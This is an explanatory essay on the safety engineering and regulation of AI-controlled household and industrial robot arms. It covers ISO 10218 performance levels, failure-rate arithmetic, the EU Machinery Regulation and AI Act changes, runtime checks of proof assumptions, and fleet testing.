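Engineers can't test a brake for 1,000 years, so they start from the failure rates of its components and then account for self-tests and backup parts. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, whose writer sat on the committee for ISO 10218, gives an example without backup parts in which the mean time to a dangerous failure is 62 years, or 1.8 failures per million hours. Self-tests that detect 90 percent of these failures would leave 0.18 per million hours undetected. ISO 13849-1 gives a higher figure of 0.443, presumably because the test equipment can fail too.

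The previous edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with a design in which no single fault disables the protection, which usually means two parallel channels. The 2025 edition includes a threshold of 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview published before that edition, lists SIL 2 with a failure rate below this threshold as an alternative. Under that alternative, a single channel is enough if it is reliable and tests itself well.

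ISO 10218:2025 also sets a default level for each function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, PL d is required for a protective stop and for the function that keeps a robot below its reduced-speed limit of at most 250 millimetres per second. An emergency stop needs only PL c, presumably because it is a backup that depends on somebody pressing a button. Designers may deviate from these defaults if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

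Very weak robots form a separate Class I, for which PL b is usually enough. The ELE Times article gives the limits as 10 kilograms, 250 millimetres per second and 50 newtons. ANSI, the US standards body, lists a test method for these robots' maximum force among the changes in the new edition.

### What a theorem about the arm can't supply

The barrier theorem takes the distance to the person as an input and assumes that the motors carry out the filter's command, so it holds equally on a certified safety controller and a cheap laptop. The safety rating, however, depends on the hardware. Every part of a protective stop has to work, so the parts' failure rates roughly add up. The rates below are invented and given in dangerous failures per million hours.

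| Part | With a safety controller | With an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Computer | 0.05 | 20 |
| Motor shut-off and brakes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 0.4 | 20.35 |
| Performance level | d | a |

The ordinary computer in this example silently stops checking once in 50,000 hours. That rate is good for a computer, but it lowers the whole function from PL d to PL a, and a better proof wouldn't change the rating.

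Failure rates describe random faults, such as a cracked solder joint. They provide little information about systematic faults, which are design mistakes that show up whenever the same conditions return. The ELE Times article considers systematic faults the bigger concern in complex technology, and objects to the old requirement for redundancy for this reason. For example, if a vision network doesn't recognise a hand in an oven glove, a second camera with the same network won't either.

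Engineers mostly deal with systematic faults through reviews, tests and documentation, but a proof that the filter's code implements the barrier inequality removes one kind of systematic fault. Errors in recognizing a hand, as with the oven glove, are harder to rule out by proof because nobody can write down in general what a hand looks like.

### Approval for one application

The first part of ISO 10218 treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). The second part covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings, so a tool such as a bread knife matters as much as the arm. The committee avoids the word "cobot" (collaborative robot) because it considers collaboration a property of the application, not the robot.

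EU law has a similar structure. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined "for a specific application". An assembly that can't yet perform a specific application counts as partly completed machinery. The manufacturer of a machine must set its limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and assess the risks within those limits.

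This works for a factory arm with one job, but not for a kitchen arm that gets a new job with every instruction. If the kitchen arm may carry 50 kinds of object from any of ten places to any other, there are 4,500 different transport tasks. An engineer who spent an hour on each would need more than two years of full-time work, and each new kind of object would add 90 hours.

### Standards for homes and for robots that balance

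ISO 10218 doesn't cover the kitchen arm because its scope excludes consumer products and service robots. The closest match is ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and professional use and includes conditions for physical contact with people. In June 2026, ISO listed the revision of ISO 13482 as a final draft in the approval phase.

Two-legged humanoid robots add a further problem because they may fall on someone if a protective stop cuts their power, whereas brakes hold a table-mounted arm in place. BSI, the British standards body, describes a gap in the standards for humanoids: ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry.

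ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft on which consultation had begun, a much earlier stage than the revision of ISO 13482 had reached. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so a humanoid that clears breakfast tables in homes is outside its scope. A separate second part will cover applications.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards have not kept up with the technology, and that researchers write far more about physical safety than about standards. Companies aren't waiting for the standards to catch up. In September 2026, Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

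China plans to make some rules for humanoids mandatory. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 3 December 2026 the industry ministry opened a one-week consultation on plans to write standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. The technical limits therefore don't exist yet.

### The law in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. How a manufacturer must show compliance depends on what the product does.

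| Part of a kitchen arm | Category in the regulation | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned safety function with "self-evolving behaviour" | Annex I, Part A | Always an independent body |
| A device that detects people | Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it follows a suitable harmonised standard |
| A logic unit that runs a fixed safety filter | Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, on the same condition |
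| A VLA with no safety function | Not listed | The manufacturer |

The last column is based on a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), written because the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially listed. A product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

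The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving". A filter that keeps learning after it is sold surely qualifies. It is less clear whether a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze also qualifies, and most of the learned filters tested so far are of this kind. A cautious manufacturer would plan for an independent assessment.

It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a home kitchen robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, but it doesn't define a household appliance. A dishwasher is a household appliance, and a robot that loads the dishwasher, folds towels and chops vegetables might be one too. The exclusion wouldn't apply to the same robot in a café, because that isn't domestic use.

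For machines with some autonomy, the regulation has requirements that seem written with general-purpose robots in mind. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and the machine must not change its own safety settings, even while learning, if that could create a hazard. Other requirements apply to every machine, such as that nothing it holds may fall, even if the power fails. This rules out a gripper that opens when it loses power.

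The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to a different list in the Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machines directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's full text. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

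| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| 7 September 2026 | ISO 10218:2025 becomes a harmonised standard under the old directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the directive |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but adds that their effect depends on what the Commission writes. It is also uncertain how well ISO 10218 fits the new regulation. Someone who helped revise the standard wrote in ELE Times that they didn't know whether it already needed an update.

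The new AI requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. AI in machinery is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category in Annex I. The UK government expects few current machines to meet both conditions.

Under the amended AI Act, AI used solely for automation or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger people is. A VLA that controls a robot carrying hot coffee provides a convenience, but its failure could scald someone, so the robot's manufacturer may not be able to rely on the exclusion for convenience.

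### The rules in the United States

The US has previously adopted ISO 10218 as R15.06. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reported that the US and Canada were working on adopting the new edition. The resulting US standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which Mattalian (2026) discusses in *Q&A*.

R15.06-2025 is a voluntary standard, unlike the EU regulation, but inspectors and courts can use such standards to judge what a careful employer would do. Like ISO 10218, it concerns industrial robots, so it wouldn't settle the kitchen arm's case.

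### Fences, speed and approval by range of tasks

A valid guarantee that the kitchen arm won't hit a person harder than the permitted limits wouldn't let its manufacturer remove any fences, because kitchens have none. Factories don't always need them either. Nelson Shea points out that a robot cell that complies with ISO 10218 can protect people with scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

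The guarantee would let the arm move faster while someone is at the table. Without it, the manufacturer might cap the speed at 0.25 metres per second. If clearing the table takes 60 movements of 1 metre each, the arm spends about four minutes moving. At up to 1 metre per second, with the acceleration and braking of the wall example, it needs a minute and a half. Saving two and a half minutes hardly matters at home, but in a café that clears 100 tables a day it adds up to more than four hours.

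Approval for a range of tasks would probably be worth more. The assumptions of a proof already describe such a range, for instance any blunt object up to 2.5 kilograms, carried at up to 1 metre per second, with a friction coefficient of at least 0.2. The manufacturer could declare this range as the intended use. An assessor would then check the proof and test the extremes of the range instead of going through 4,500 transports. If the worst case for each quantity lies at one end of its range, as it does for the load, four quantities give only 16 combinations to test.

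The phrase "defined task and movement space" seems to allow this, since a space can contain many tasks. But the definition of machinery refers to a specific application, and it is unclear whether an assessor would accept "moving household objects within these limits" as one.

A declared range would also help with software updates. Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain additional protection. If the proof relies on no assumptions about the VLA, a new version that lets the arm stack bowls shouldn't count as a substantial modification, provided that bowls are within the declared range, but one that lets it carve a roast might.

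The guarantee might affect how the law classifies the VLA. If an independent filter provably stops every dangerous command, the manufacturer can argue that a VLA failure would not endanger anyone. But this argument covers only the harms that the proof addresses.

### Checking the assumptions while the arm runs

An approval for a range of tasks is only as reliable as the arm's ability to detect when it has left that range, so each assumption needs its own check.

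| Assumption | Check while running | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The load is at most 2.5 kg | Torque during a slow first lift | Put the object back down |
| The arm follows its planned path | Joint sensors compared with the plan | Brake and hold |
| The camera images are recent | Timestamps compared with a separate clock | Hold still and keep the object level |
| The cameras see everything near the arm | Comparison with a different type of sensor | Slow down, then hold still |
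| The brakes are strong enough | Motors push against the brakes at start-up | Don't start |
| The plate doesn't slip | Slip sensors in the fingertips | Grip harder, up to the plate's limit |

Some of these checks are much better than others. The arm can weigh every new pot and test its brakes every morning. But comparing two sensors won't reveal a child under the table if neither detects the child, and a slip sensor reacts only after the plate has begun to slip.

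False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. If the arm checks an assumption 100 times per second and one check in a million raises a false alarm, it stops needlessly about every 2.8 hours. If it checks six assumptions this way, it stops about every 28 minutes, and the owner will soon look for a way to switch the checks off.

If the safety argument relies on a check, the check is part of the protective function and needs a safety rating too. A monitor that runs on the same computer as the VLA can fail at the same time as the assumption it checks, for example when the computer overheats.

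### What the arm does when an assumption fails

Stopping is the usual response in a factory, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that it can create risks when an industrial robot loses its authorisation in the middle of a task. He recommends that companies approve a way out of each action in advance, withdraw authorisation at random moments to test what the robot does, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

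The same approach suits the kitchen arm. Braking is enough when its hand is empty, but when it is carrying a plate it must also keep its grip. With a pot of hot coffee, it must slow down gently and then hold the pot level or put it down. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks".

The response to a failed assumption also has to be safe without relying on that assumption. If the cameras stop working, the arm can't search for a free spot on the table, so it has to hold the pot still and call for help. If the load is too heavy, the prepared braking motion may no longer be safe, which is another reason to weigh objects during a slow first lift.

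Holding still is only a temporary solution. After ten minutes the motors may be hot, and someone might try to take the pot out of the gripper. The designer has to decide what the arm does then, and the instructions for use should explain it.

### Evidence after an accident

Suppose the arm bumps and badly bruises someone's hand. Without a guarantee, an investigator has recordings of a neural network with billions of parameters, but no list of what should have been true. A proof lists its assumptions, so the investigator can check each one against the log. If the log shows a load of 2.4 kilograms, fresh camera images and normal braking, but no hand near the arm, the likely cause is a perception error. If the log shows that every assumption held, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

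The Machinery Regulation already requires some of the records an investigator would need. Autonomous machines with software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. Records of installed safety software versions must remain available for five years. The version records let an investigator check whether the program that ran was the one the proof covers.

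These records have limits as evidence. The log contains what the sensors measured, so it can't show where the hand really was. The regulation provides for these records only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to national authorities, so an injured person who wants to see them needs a different legal basis.

### What would stay the same

The manufacturer would still need rated sensors, computers and brakes, an emergency stop, and a risk assessment that includes harms the proof doesn't cover. The regulation requires protection against hot materials, for example. If the safety function is a self-evolving learned system, an independent body has to assess it, however good the proof is.

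The law also wouldn't require a guarantee. Under the regulation, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the machine has to come as close as possible. This could eventually encourage manufacturers to use proofs, because once several of them sell arms with proven filters, it becomes harder for another to argue that the state of the art doesn't allow them.

### Keeping learned components out of the safety function

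Many safety engineers would let the VLA output any command and put a small, fixed function between it and the motors. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for such a function, review every line of its code and keep it unchanged when the VLA changes. In the EU, this design can also let them avoid the mandatory independent assessment for self-evolving systems.

A fixed function can't distinguish a hand from a napkin. Somebody at the breakfast table is always within reach, so a rule that keeps the arm a metre away from anything that moves would stop it for the whole meal. The function therefore has to be designed for the possibility that the arm might touch a person's face at any moment. With the limit of 0.11 joules for a face, an arm that acts like a 4-kilogram mass and carries a 2.5-kilogram pot can move at up to 0.18 metres per second. If every object might have a sharp edge, the limit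 of 0.02 joules reduces that to 0.08 metres per second.

At 0.18 metres per second, each 1-metre movement takes about 6 seconds, which is slow but usable. Moving this slowly is probably the best way to protect people from collisions in a home today. It requires no camera and no guess about where the person will reach, but it doesn't prevent scalds.

### Proving safety for the learned system

One reason to include learned components is that a fixed function misses some harms. An arm needs learned vision to recognise that a pot is full, a knife is sharp or a child is reaching for the handle. If the arm relies on such vision anyway, it seems better to state the conditions under which it works and bound its errors than to leave it out of the safety argument. The filters that predict spills and falling towers show that learned components can reduce harms for which nobody has a formula.

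The available bounds are much weaker than the ratings that standards require. A network with a 95 percent conformal guarantee is far too weak for a function that must reach PL d, and a strong enough guarantee would require far more calibration cases than anyone is likely to collect.

Designers can still use learned components if those components can only make the arm's behaviour more cautious. The fixed function sets a speed that is always safe for collisions, and a learned detector may lower it, for example when it recognises hot coffee near a person. If the detector misses the coffee, the arm is no more dangerous than it would be without the detector. This works as long as slowing down is safe, so the detector should not be able to trigger an abrupt stop. But the arm can't use learned vision to go faster, even though much of the commercial value lies in doing so.

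### Relying on large-scale testing and monitoring

Supporters of testing argue that the harms that matter most are the ones nobody has listed. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) presents this case, citing Erikk Cass of iMerit. A home with children, pets and half-hidden objects produces situations that no engineer has thought of, so the robots have to learn from every failure, as self-driving cars do. Cass adds that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong earlier in its decisions. He thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems needed to learn from failures.

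Current fleets are too small to provide the evidence. Agility reports 65,000 hours of robot operation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the dangerous failure rate would be one per 21,700 hours, which is 46 times the highest rate that PL d allows.

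A large fleet would collect enough operating hours quickly. If 100,000 home robots each work three hours a day, they complete 3 million hours in ten days. But this would test the robots on the people in those homes, and if the true rate were one injury per 100,000 hours, about 30 people would be injured.

A manufacturer can limit these injuries by delivering a small batch first. With 1,000 robots in use, the same flaw would cause about one injury a month, and the company could fix it before delivering the other 99,000. In the EU, monitoring this batch can't replace protection built in before the sale, because the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to assess and reduce the risks before then. But monitoring would catch a hazard that probably no one's assumptions would have covered, such as a frayed tablecloth that pulls a hot pot into someone's lap.
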